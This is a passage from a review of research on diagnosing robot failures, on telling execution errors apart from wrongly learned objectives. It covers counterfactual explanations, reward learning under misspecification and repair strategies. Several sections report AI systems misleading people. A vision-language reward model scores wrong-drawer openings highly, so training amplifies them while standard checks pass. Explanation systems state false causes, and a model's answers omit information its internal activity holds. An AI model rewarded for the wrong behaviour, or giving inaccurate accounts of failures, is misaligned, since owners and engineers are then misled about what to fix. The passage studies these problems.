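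Both papers report early results from robots whose builders knew every possible fault in advance. Das and colleagues also assume that the robot's plan is sound, which rules out a wrong objective as the cause of a failure.

### Scenes in which the robot would have succeeded

An explanation can also show what would have had to be different for the agent to act as a person wanted. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) combines a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action, with a second network trained to run the prediction backwards. Given the action the person wanted, the second network generates a picture of the scene in which the agent would have taken it.

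They tested these pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world. The recipes used odd ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense. The researchers had trained the agents in an unchanging world and then altered one thing in it. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at each of those moments. Participants then chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess would be right one time in 16.

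| What the researchers changed | Correct without the pictures | Correct with the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an object the agent needed | 33% | 86% |
| Removed an object the agent needed | 42% | 84% |
| Blocked an object the agent needed | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an object the agent didn't need | 3% | 27% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

This is a large improvement, and people took no longer to answer. But all four causes were changes to the surroundings, and participants knew to look for such a change, so nobody had to consider whether the agent was pursuing the wrong goal. The hardest case came closest to a wrong goal, because the agent had learned to depend on an object that was irrelevant to the task, much as a robot might learn to head for the sink instead of the rack. About three people in four got this case wrong even with the pictures.

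Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, developed a related method called a counterfactual demonstration. Suppose a robot that learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs crashes while fetching a glass one. Its owner can't tell whether the glass, the position of the mug or the coffee table caused the crash, so the owner demonstrates the task once. A program then looks for the smallest set of changes to the scene, $\Delta$, that would make the robot's own policy act like the owner:

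$$\min_{\Delta}\ \text{number of changes in } \Delta \quad \text{such that} \quad |a_t^{\text{cf}} - a_t^{h}| < \epsilon \ \text{ at every time } t$$

Here $a_t^{h}$ is the owner's action, $a_t^{\text{cf}}$ is the robot's action in the altered scene, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed between the two actions. If changing the glass mug to a ceramic one is enough to bring the difference within this limit, the owner sees the robot fail with the glass mug and succeed with the ceramic one.

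Twenty people diagnosed 12 failures in two simple navigation games and a simulated tabletop task with a robot arm. The cause could be a changed colour or shape, a new distracting object, or something else, such as a new location. In all three settings, people named the cause more accurately when they saw the counterfactual demonstrations. Accuracy improved most in the arm task, which had 29 possible shapes and 81 possible colours. Some of the improvement may come from a second look, because Peng and colleagues describe showing people each failure alone before the counterfactual.

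People also had to say whether the change should matter for the task. For example, if the task is to go to the blue object, a red one is not an acceptable substitute, even if the robot would succeed only with the red one. People correctly rejected the substitute in 79% of such cases. They were judging the change against the intended objective, which the researchers had given them, and did not have to work out which objective the robot had learned.

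### Gaps in a learned reward function

Explanations can also address the objective directly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who demonstrates how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the arm sometimes passes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. A robot that learns from these demonstrations can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

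The mathematics shows why the two look alike. Merker and colleagues extend the formula for choices that Jeon and colleagues used, giving each feature of the task its own reliability:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

As in the weighted sum for rewards, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is a feature of the movement $\tau$, such as its distance from the laptop, and $\theta_i$ is the weight the person gives it. The new term, $\beta_i$, is how consistently they attended to that feature while demonstrating. Only the product $\beta_i\theta_i$ affects the demonstrations. It is zero both for an indifferent person ($\theta_i = 0$) and for an inattentive one ($\beta_i = 0$), so they demonstrate in the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem describes the same kind of problem, in which behaviour reveals only the combined effect of what someone wants and how well they pursue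 it.

The demonstrations show which features the robot should ask about. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the cup stays 9 to 11 centimetres above the table, but its distance from the laptop ranges from 10 to 60 centimetres. The person evidently controlled the height and not the distance. The program compares the variation in each feature with the variation that simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to that feature and when they ignore it. If the person seems to have ignored a feature, the program classes it as underspecified, and the robot names it and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

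When learning from the new demonstrations, the program assigns a high $\beta_i$ to the named feature and a low one to the other features. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations. In simulations, these targeted requests usually recovered the true reward function faster than requests about random features. The benefit was small when the neglected feature was the cup's height, because movements that satisfied the other preferences often kept the cup low anyway.

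The method uses a language model to remove features that people probably don't care about, such as the distance to a fork. If the language model removes one that matters, the robot never asks about it. If the robot asks someone who doesn't care about the laptop to focus on it, that person may take the request as a hint and start avoiding the laptop. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

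In a test of the requests, 12 people guided a real Franka arm by hand. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry the mug as it had learned to, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. That feature was the distance to a person in one task and to a laptop in the other. Everyone knew in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and electronics.

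| Request | Change in reward quality |
|---|---|
| Explanation | +0.021 |
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot | −0.016 |

A change of 1 would equal the full range of true rewards among the test movements, so all of these effects are small. The explanation was also always correct, which a deployed system couldn't guarantee.

The gain came from combining the explanation with the special weighting. Without the weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed reward quality by −0.017, about the same as the others. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanation is still useful because it gives the program grounds for assuming what the person was attending to, but the study doesn't establish that it improved the demonstrations themselves.

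People who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had neglected. After an explanation, nearly everyone reported concentrating on the right feature, but the explanation had just named it. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching and two preferred no guidance. One participant said that seeing the robot's chosen path made its flaws easier to identify, but people who only watched were often wrong, so a preference for one kind of feedback is not evidence that it leads to better diagnoses.

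People could misunderstand even a correct explanation. When the robot expressed uncertainty about its distance to the laptop, some participants demonstrated a safe working distance while others moved the arm as far away as possible. The saliency maps that Mahmud and colleagues tested had a similar weakness because they showed that a feature mattered but not in which direction.

In effect, participants who watched the robot only had to work out which of four preferences it hadn't learned, not whether a badly calibrated arm had made it pass close to the laptop.

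### Accurate software and informed people

Software can identify a cause correctly without anyone understanding it. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation system for a TIAGo home robot, with a separate explainer for each part of the robot, including its planner, navigation and speech. When someone asks a question, a selector chooses which explainer answers.

The researchers staged 20 situations, such as a blocked path, a robot still plugged into its charger and a plan that didn't fulfil the request. They varied the instructions and questions to get 180 explanations each from HEXAR and two alternatives.

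| System | Named the root cause | Included something false | Named the cause with nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% |
| One language model that reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| All the explainers, with their answers merged | 92% | 32% | 67% |

Three of the paper's authors scored the explanations without knowing which system had produced them. No users took part, so the 97% measures how often HEXAR's text contained the right cause, not how often a reader would have understood it or chosen the right repair.

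HEXAR selected the right explainer 179 times out of 180. In the exception, the robot was supposed to deliver a book to the living room, but its plan left out the trip. When asked why the robot hadn't gone there, HEXAR selected the navigation explainer, which lacked the information to answer. The selector normally looks for a part that has reported a failure. No part had, so a language model had to choose an explainer based on the wording of the question. A robot that competently pursues a wrong objective would create the same difficulty, because none of its parts would report a failure.

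Other systems have less information. *F4R* (2026) found both the first failed step and its cause in 69 of 80 failed attempts, but it misdiagnosed some attempts in which the lighting or camera angle had changed. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), Pathak and Krishna simulated objects slipping from a gripper because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A classifier identified the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force readings, but no classifier got above 55% from camera images.

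Pathak and Krishna then asked six vision-language models to diagnose failures from images. None did better than always guessing the most common cause. Some models often chose "cannot be determined" when it was the last option on the list. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested, moving that option to the top reduced such answers from 78–100% to at most 6%. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. Four of the six models beat the guessing baseline once they received the force readings as text, so missing data explained much of the problem. A model's internal signals may also contain a cause that its answer omits, so *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026) measures the signals and the answer separately.

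### How a wrong explanation can take hold

A wrong explanation can read as smoothly as a correct one. In one of HEXAR's tests, the robot couldn't fetch a coffee because it was plugged into its charger. The system that merged all the answers reported this correctly, but also falsely reported that the robot's plan had been wrong. An owner who believed the second claim would look for a planning fault that didn't exist.

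Watching the robot again may not reveal that its explanation was wrong. Suppose the robot that leaves mugs beside the rack does so because of a learned preference, but its explanation names a miscalibrated arm. If the owner initially considered the two causes equally likely and expects such explanations to be right nine times in ten, the owner's odds are now 9 to 1 in favour of the arm.

Watching the robot handle more mugs can't distinguish these two causes, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. If the robot repeats its explanation each time and the owner mistakenly counts each repetition as new evidence, the owner's odds rise to 81 to 1 after the second mug and 729 to 1 after the third. Moving the rack would expose the mistake, but an owner who already believes they know the cause has less reason to try it.

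People seem inclined to accept what such systems tell them. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a home healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered, and participants most often concluded that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. This was true whether the robot disclosed a lot or a little about its workings. Someone who clearly asked for the left-hand rack might similarly start to doubt having done so if the robot insisted on the right-hand one.

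*Let people fail!* (2024) suggests that its participants followed an explaining agent's advice uncritically, which could reflect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. *Show Me How* (2025) describes a similar tendency among novices who used explanations expanded by a language model, though it didn't measure over-reliance directly.

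Banerjee and colleagues deliberately made some of their suggestions about robot failures inaccurate. People completed the task less often when 90% of the suggestions were accurate than when 80% or 100% were. The researchers see this as a sign of overtrust, presumably because people notice frequent errors and become more careful. The drop seemed smaller when people received both diagnoses and recommended actions, but the statistical model didn't include this comparison. Wrong diagnoses and wrong actions always appeared together, so the study can't show whether a correct diagnosis would protect someone from a bad recommendation.

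An explanation can also point to the objective when the fault is in execution. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) presents a way to extract an agent's intended outcomes and warns that attributing the wrong intention could lead to unnecessary or harmful changes. Its proofs rule out such errors for agents that store their estimates in a simple table, but not for those that use deep networks.

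One safeguard is to let people reject an explanation. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) let users of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm do this. If the robot can't open a drawer because it has recorded the drawer as already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system corrects its record. This works when the user can see what the robot got wrong, as with the drawer, but a user can't see a calibration error or a learned preference. Besch and colleagues leave mismatched goals to future work.

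### An experiment with both kinds of cause

No published study appears to mix execution errors and wrong objectives in one task and test whether an explanation helps people tell them apart. In the studies of halted robots and altered scenes, people never had to consider that the robot might have learned the wrong objective, while in the study by Merker and colleagues, they never had to consider that it might have moved badly.

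Some studies come close to testing whether explanations help people tell a wrong objective from an execution error. Violette and colleagues showed people fumbles and wrong objects in the same task, but gave them no explanations. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) built a bot for a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* that explains its current goal and how dangerous it expects an action to be. They report that 13 people who weren't experts in machine learning could diagnose and repair its behaviour. But each repair gives the bot a new goal and also retrains its predictions about the game, so a successful repair doesn't show whether the goal or the predictions were wrong.

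Researchers could run the missing experiment with the misplaced mug. They could either change a modular robot's goal to a fixed spot on the counter or shift its calibration by 20 centimetres, so that both faults put the mug in the same place. They could even show the same video for both faults. People who saw only the video could then do no better than chance, so any improvement would have to come from the explanation.

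Each participant would get one of four treatments:

- no explanation
- an explanation that gives only the failed action, such as "I did not put the mug in the rack"
- a correct explanation of the cause
- an equally fluent explanation that names the other cause

People could name the cause by repeating the explanation, so they should also be asked to choose between recalibrating the arm and correcting its goal. They should also predict where the mug will land after someone moves the rack, since the two faults would then put it in different places. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes a set of ways to assess people's understanding of a reward function, which could supply further questions.

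Participants would then watch the robot with the rack in its new position and answer again. If people given the wrong explanation changed their answers less often than people given none, the explanation would have made the misdiagnosis harder to correct.

The researchers would need to score the two causes separately, because someone who always blames the arm would identify every calibration error but miss every wrong goal, for an average of 50%. They would also need larger groups than most of these studies had. With one answer per person, it would take about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% correct.

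## How a wrong diagnosis misdirects the repair

A wrong diagnosis does most of its harm when someone acts on it. If a robot drops things because its grip is weak, an owner who blames its objective may train away a correct preference, and the robot will still drop things. An engineer who blames clumsiness when the objective is wrong may train the robot to do the wrong thing more reliably. When a failure has several causes, even a correct repair of one can appear to have done nothing.

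### Blaming the route for a dropped cup

Suppose a robot carries coffee across a desk. Route A keeps clear of a laptop, and route B is short but passes over it. The reward function is a weighted sum of two features, clearance from the laptop and shortness. Route A has feature values (1, 0), and route B has (0, 1). The owner cares only about the laptop, so the weights are correctly set to (1, 0).

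The robot takes A, its grip slips, and the cup falls. It then takes B and happens to keep hold of the cup. When it asks which trip was better, the owner picks B.

The robot learns from this answer with the formula for choices that Jeon and colleagues used. Route A scores 1 and route B scores 0, so if the owner's reliability is 1, the robot expects the owner to prefer B with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0} + e^{1}} \approx 0.269$$

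The usual update shifts the weights towards the chosen route, and shifts them further the more surprising the choice was. With a step size of 1,

$$\theta' = \theta + \big(1 - P(B)\big)\big(\phi(B) - \phi(A)\big) = (1, 0) + 0.731 \times (-1, 1) = (0.269,\ 0.731)$$

B now scores higher than A, so the robot carries coffee over the laptop with the same weak grip. If it drops a cup there and the owner then picks A, another update gives (0.882, 0.118) and sends the robot back to A. The reward function can swing back and forth like this for as long as the grip keeps slipping.

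The robot attributes the owner's answer to the route because its features don't include the fall. If we add a third feature for whether the cup fell, with a weight of −3, the trip along A scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the robot expects the owner to prefer B with probability 0.88. Because the robot already expected the owner's answer, the weights barely change, to (0.88, 0.12, −3.12), and it keeps using A. But if the third weight starts at 0, the update gives (0.27, 0.73, −0.73). The robot learns that falls are bad, but it still switches to B.

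*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* notes that the usual model always assumes people judge by outcomes.<br>

A robot could instead assume that people judge decisions by regret, meaning how far a decision falls short of the best available choice. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares the two assumptions, and the 2023 paper concludes that regret describes real preferences better. Someone who judges by regret could still prefer A after the fall, since the route was a good choice and the slip was bad luck. But the owner in this example judged by the outcome. A robot that assumed the owner judged by regret would again learn the wrong lesson, that A had been a bad decision.

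Physical corrections can mislead a robot in the same way. Wang and colleagues' study of people supervising a robot arm points out that methods that learn from corrections assume people step in only when the robot's behaviour departs too far from the correct goal. That assumption fails when someone grabs the arm to save a slipping cup.

### Ignoring corrections that no objective explains

A robot can protect itself to some extent by checking whether any objective it knows about would explain a correction. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a method for this, building on *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018). The robot compares the push it received with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount:

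$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest equivalent push, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ reflects how much people try to save effort. A high $\hat{\beta}$ means the push was an efficient way to change something the robot knows about.

Suppose a person pushes with a strength of 5, and the cup ends up closer to the table. If a push of 4.9 would have lowered the cup just as much, the person probably wanted it lower. If a push of 1 would have been enough, $\hat{\beta}$ is about 24 times smaller than in the first case, and the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot scales its learning step by the estimated probability that one of its objectives explains the push, so an unexplained push changes the weights very little.

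Twelve people tested the method on a real robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's features didn't include the one people were correcting. In those tasks, the new method brought the robot closer to the desired movement than ordinary learning did, and people reported less unintended learning. When the robot's features included the relevant one, the two methods performed about equally well.

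This could help when someone lunges for a slipping cup and knocks the arm sideways. The push would be strong but would change the distance to the laptop only slightly, so the robot would mostly ignore it. The method would not help with the owner's choice of B over A, because a preference for short routes explains that choice perfectly.

Bobu and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests. They asked people to demonstrate a path that kept the cup away from their bodies, a feature missing from the robot's model. Some paths also avoided a laptop, and from one such path the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. More varied demonstrations lowered its confidence. Similarly, if the owner picks B after one fall and A after the next, no set of weights makes both choices likely. The robot could then detect that its model is missing something, but several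 cups would have broken by that point.

Even when the method works, it only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction. An unexplained correction could come from a missing feature or from a weak grip, and $\hat{\beta}$ doesn't distinguish them.

### Improving the skill of a robot with the wrong objective

The opposite mistake is to treat a wrong objective as a lack of skill. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with a learned transition model, which predicts the results of each action, and a learned reward model, which scores those results. Better predictions usually make the system more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, they can also make it more competent at reaching the wrong goal.

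Suppose people want a robot to put mugs in the left-hand rack, but it has learned to prefer the right-hand one. In 100 attempts, it puts 60 mugs in the wrong rack and drops 40 on the floor. After an engineer improves its grip, it puts 95 in the wrong rack and drops 5. The robot breaks fewer mugs, but it still never puts one in the left-hand rack.

*PerturBot* (2026) describes a similar problem in robots that learn by imitation. If a robot has learned a shortcut, more demonstrations of the same kind make it better in situations where the shortcut works, but may not help where the shortcut fails.

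### Training that made a robot open the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when engineers train a robot on a faulty reward. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

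Luo and colleagues trained the policy with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and gave it 5,040 practice attempts in each training run. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. In most of its other failures it made little progress, so an engineer might reasonably have decided that it needed more practice.

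The scores came from Robometer, a vision-language model that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight pictures of the attempt. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the policy with a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, or with the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points, on 512 test attempts.

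| Source of the reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Measured opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five main training runs with Robometer raised the rates of both success and wrong-object failure. On average, the policy ended with 27.4% successes and 25.0% wrong-object failures, while other failures fell from 68.7% to 47.6%. Training mostly turned failures that made no progress into competent drawer openings, about half of them on the wrong drawer.

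The comparison with the measured reward shows that practice alone didn't cause this, because only the reward differed, while the starting policy, training method and amount of practice were the same. Robometer's scores were therefore a misspecified objective. The underlying fault was in language grounding. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

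This differs slightly from the case Ngo, Chan and Mindermann describe, in which the skill improves but the goal stays the same. Here, training improved the robot's skill and also strengthened its tendency to open the wrong drawer.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Robometer passed two checks that engineers commonly run on reward models. It distinguished successes from failures, and the robot succeeded more often as training continued.

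The standard measure for the first check is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was 0.539, but these made up only 72 of the 424 failures. Against the other 352 it was 0.914, and the overall figure is a weighted average:

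$$\frac{72}{424} \times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424} \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

Even if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

Other reward models also give too much credit for apparent progress. *Position* (2026), which argues that reward models need more examples of bad behaviour, tested three models on videos of real robot failures. The models' scores kept rising, even in the frames that showed the failure.

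The second check passed because the success rate really did rise. To explain how this can happen alongside more wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. In simplified notation,

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{\eta\, r(\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is an attempt, $r(\tau)$ is its score and $\eta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. When $\eta$ is small, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is higher than the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can take the place of any other attempt. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so both outcomes should become more common.

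We can roughly estimate the effect by giving every attempt the average score for its outcome and setting $\eta$ to 2. The averages imply a score of about 0.18 for the other failures. The formula then multiplies successes by 3.6, wrong-object failures by 3.4 and other failures by 1.4. After rescaling to 100%, it predicts 30% successes, 23% wrong-object failures and 47% other failures. The measured shares were 27%, 25% and 48%. Although $\eta$ was chosen to fit these shares, the calculation shows that wrong-object failures can become more common even when successes score slightly higher.

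Stronger optimization can make the problem easier to notice. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues froze the network that produced movements and used training only to choose which of 24 fixed noise patterns the network started from. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Training had concentrated on wrong-object failures because they had the highest scores, and an engineer would have noticed the resulting drop in successes.

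### Testing and repairing the reward before training

The rule about average scores lets engineers test a reward model before using it. They run the starting policy, label each outcome and compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of competing attempts. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 attempts, far fewer than a single training run requires.

Identifying the competing attempts takes some care. In a second task, a robot had to stack a red cube on a block with another cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so wrong stacks took the place of right ones. With two similar cubes, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks from one particular position, whichever cube had been there. The researchers predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only if the wrong cube started in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement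 and fell from 18% to zero in two others.

The test's prediction was right in all nine studies, and in seven of them Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. The studies cover only two tasks, so it is not yet clear how well the rule works on other tasks.

If the test predicts trouble, training more gently only slows the growth of wrong-object failures. The researchers instead changed the pictures that Robometer scored. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original position and redrew the pictures. An attempt that opened only the upper drawer then looked as though nothing had happened. When they redrew the final scene without resetting the objects, training still increased wrong-object failures, so the reset prevented the increase.

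They also ran the simulator-trained policies on a real Franka arm, without further training, for 120 trials of each kind:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with the measured opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with Robometer and redrawn pictures | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The gap in wrong-object failures between Robometer and the measured reward is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the direction of the gap is fairly certain but its size is uncertain.

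The redrawn pictures need no labelled outcomes, but they need a simulator. They could also cause problems when the robot has to move an unnamed object to do its job, such as a can that blocks a mug. A simpler fix is to give no reward whenever an unnamed object moves, but this failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

### Failures with more than one cause

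A correct but incomplete diagnosis can still lead to a failed repair. *Which Hand Was Late?* reports an experiment in which two simulated arms had to unlock a door. One arm put a square key in the lock and turned it, while the other pushed the door. The key sprang back when released, so the arms had to act at the same time. The push also had to exceed a threshold that changed with every attempt and that none of the robot's sensors measured.

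The researchers ran 758 attempts to open 17 doors, adding one fault to most attempts. The door opened in 174 attempts. In another 198, one of the arms made the wrong movement, for example by not pushing the key in far enough. In the remaining 386, both arms made the right movements but the door stayed shut because the arms acted at different times, the push was too weak, or both. The researchers replayed these failures with different corrections.

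| Cause | Failures | Opened after correcting the timing | Opened after a harder push | Opened after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 133 | 127 | – | – |
| Weak push | 134 | – | 81 | – |
| Both | 119 | 3 | 0 | 81 |

An engineer who tried each correction separately on the failures with two causes would nearly always conclude that neither was needed, as with entangled components.

Better use of the existing sensors would not solve the problem. If the key turned too late, the push was already over, and whether it would have been strong enough depended on the hidden threshold. The researchers calculated that when the arm with the key was late, no passive reading could distinguish a failure caused by timing alone from one in which the push was also too weak better than chance. Finding out required an intervention, such as correcting the timing and trying again.

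They then compared four ways of choosing a repair, with at most two tries per failure:

| Policy | Repaired on the first try | Repaired within two tries | Failures in which the robot pushed harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause and try one correction at a time | 206 | 211 | 261 |
| Escalate | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Use the true cause | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Make both corrections immediately | 297 | 297 | 386 |

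The escalating policy checks only whether the arms acted at the same time. It first makes the matching correction and, if the door stays shut, makes both corrections together. This repaired 86 more failures than naming a single cause did. Within two tries, it repaired as many failures as knowing the true cause did.

Making both corrections immediately, without diagnosis, worked just as well and was faster. In this experiment, the only benefit of escalating was that the robot pushed harder in 63 fewer cases, which matters only if a hard push can break the lock.

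All these causes are execution errors. A scripted controller moved the arms, and the goal was always to open the door, so the experiment doesn't show how well a robot could escalate from repairing its grip to changing its objective. Making every correction at once would also be riskier if one of them changed the objective. A harder push does little damage if the timing was the only fault, but changing a correct reward function creates a new fault.

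The researchers also asked Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, whether a particular hand had been late. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated late hands from weak pushes with an AUROC of about 0.98, but the model's own answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Across three wordings, their AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 for the hand with the key and from 0.37 to 0.97 for the hand that pushed.

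The model's activity therefore contained information that its answers often left out. But removing the pattern the classifier relied on barely changed the answers, so the model may not have been using it. When the model was first shown a successful attempt, the median AUROC of its answers rose from 0.50 to 0.97 for the hand with the key, and from 0.60 to 0.79 for the other hand. An engineer who relies on such a model should at least ask the question in several ways and give it a successful attempt for comparison.

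### Which repair to try first

If someone retrains the objective of a robot whose actual problem is a weak grip, the robot will keep dropping cups, which gives them a reason to reconsider the diagnosis. They can undo the retraining by restoring the old weights, if they saved them. They also need to remove or relabel the misleading comparison, or the next round of training would distort the objective again.

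Improving a robot's skill when its objective is wrong is a harder mistake to detect, because some of the familiar signs of failure become rarer. In the drawer task, training with Robometer reduced the total failure rate from 82.8% to 72.6%, while wrong-object failures rose by more than three-quarters. Onlookers may also mistake wrong-object failures for successes. The harm depends on the task. Putting a mug in the wrong rack is better than breaking it, but reliably throwing away the wrong papers may be worse than dropping papers.

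The cost of each repair matters as well as its chance of working. Suppose an engineer is sure that either the grip or the learned objective is at fault, but not both. New finger pads take 1 hour to fit, and new demonstrations and retraining take 20 hours. If the grip is at fault with probability $p$, the expected times are

$$\text{pads first: } 1 + 20(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{retraining first: } 20 + p$$

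Fitting the pads first takes less time on average when $p$ is above 1/21, or about 5%. Even an engineer who strongly suspects the objective should therefore try the pads first, if the test afterwards is reliable and an unnecessary repair does no harm.

Testing a repair reliably takes more than one or two attempts. An unrepaired robot that drops 3 mugs in 10 still has a 17% chance of carrying five in a row, and only at nine in a row does that chance fall below 5%. The engineer should also record where each mug ends up, because a preference for the wrong rack would not show up in a count of drops.

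The pads can also hide a penalty on grip force. Some inexpensive repairs can do damage, too. Pushing a door harder can break it, and a spill while testing a doubtful grip on a full cup above a laptop can cost more than retraining. The engineer can test with an empty cup or choose another repair.

If a robot holds a mug firmly and sets it down neatly in the wrong place, a weak grip is an unlikely cause. The easiest repair may be to edit the goal statement, which in a modular robot takes seconds and is just as easy to undo.

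Engineers can also add corrections around a VLA without retraining it. In their study of long household tasks, Wang and colleagues added tools for each source of failure they had found, including a memory of earlier camera images, a check on whether the target was within reach, and small adjustments to the hand's position. Success rose from 19% to 47% in simulation, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a real robot. Because the VLA didn't change, an engineer could switch off any tool that proved unnecessary.

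After a wrong diagnosis, unnecessary corrections can pile up. In the study by Chen and colleagues of AI models that write robot programs, the models often responded to collisions by adding retries, larger clearances and higher starting positions, without working out the spatial relationship between the held object, the obstacles and the robot's path. Programs first developed with exact object positions also tended to keep their structure after the robot had to rely on cameras. This helped with some tasks, such as threading, but in the wrench-hanging task these programs succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 63% for programs developed with cameras from the start.
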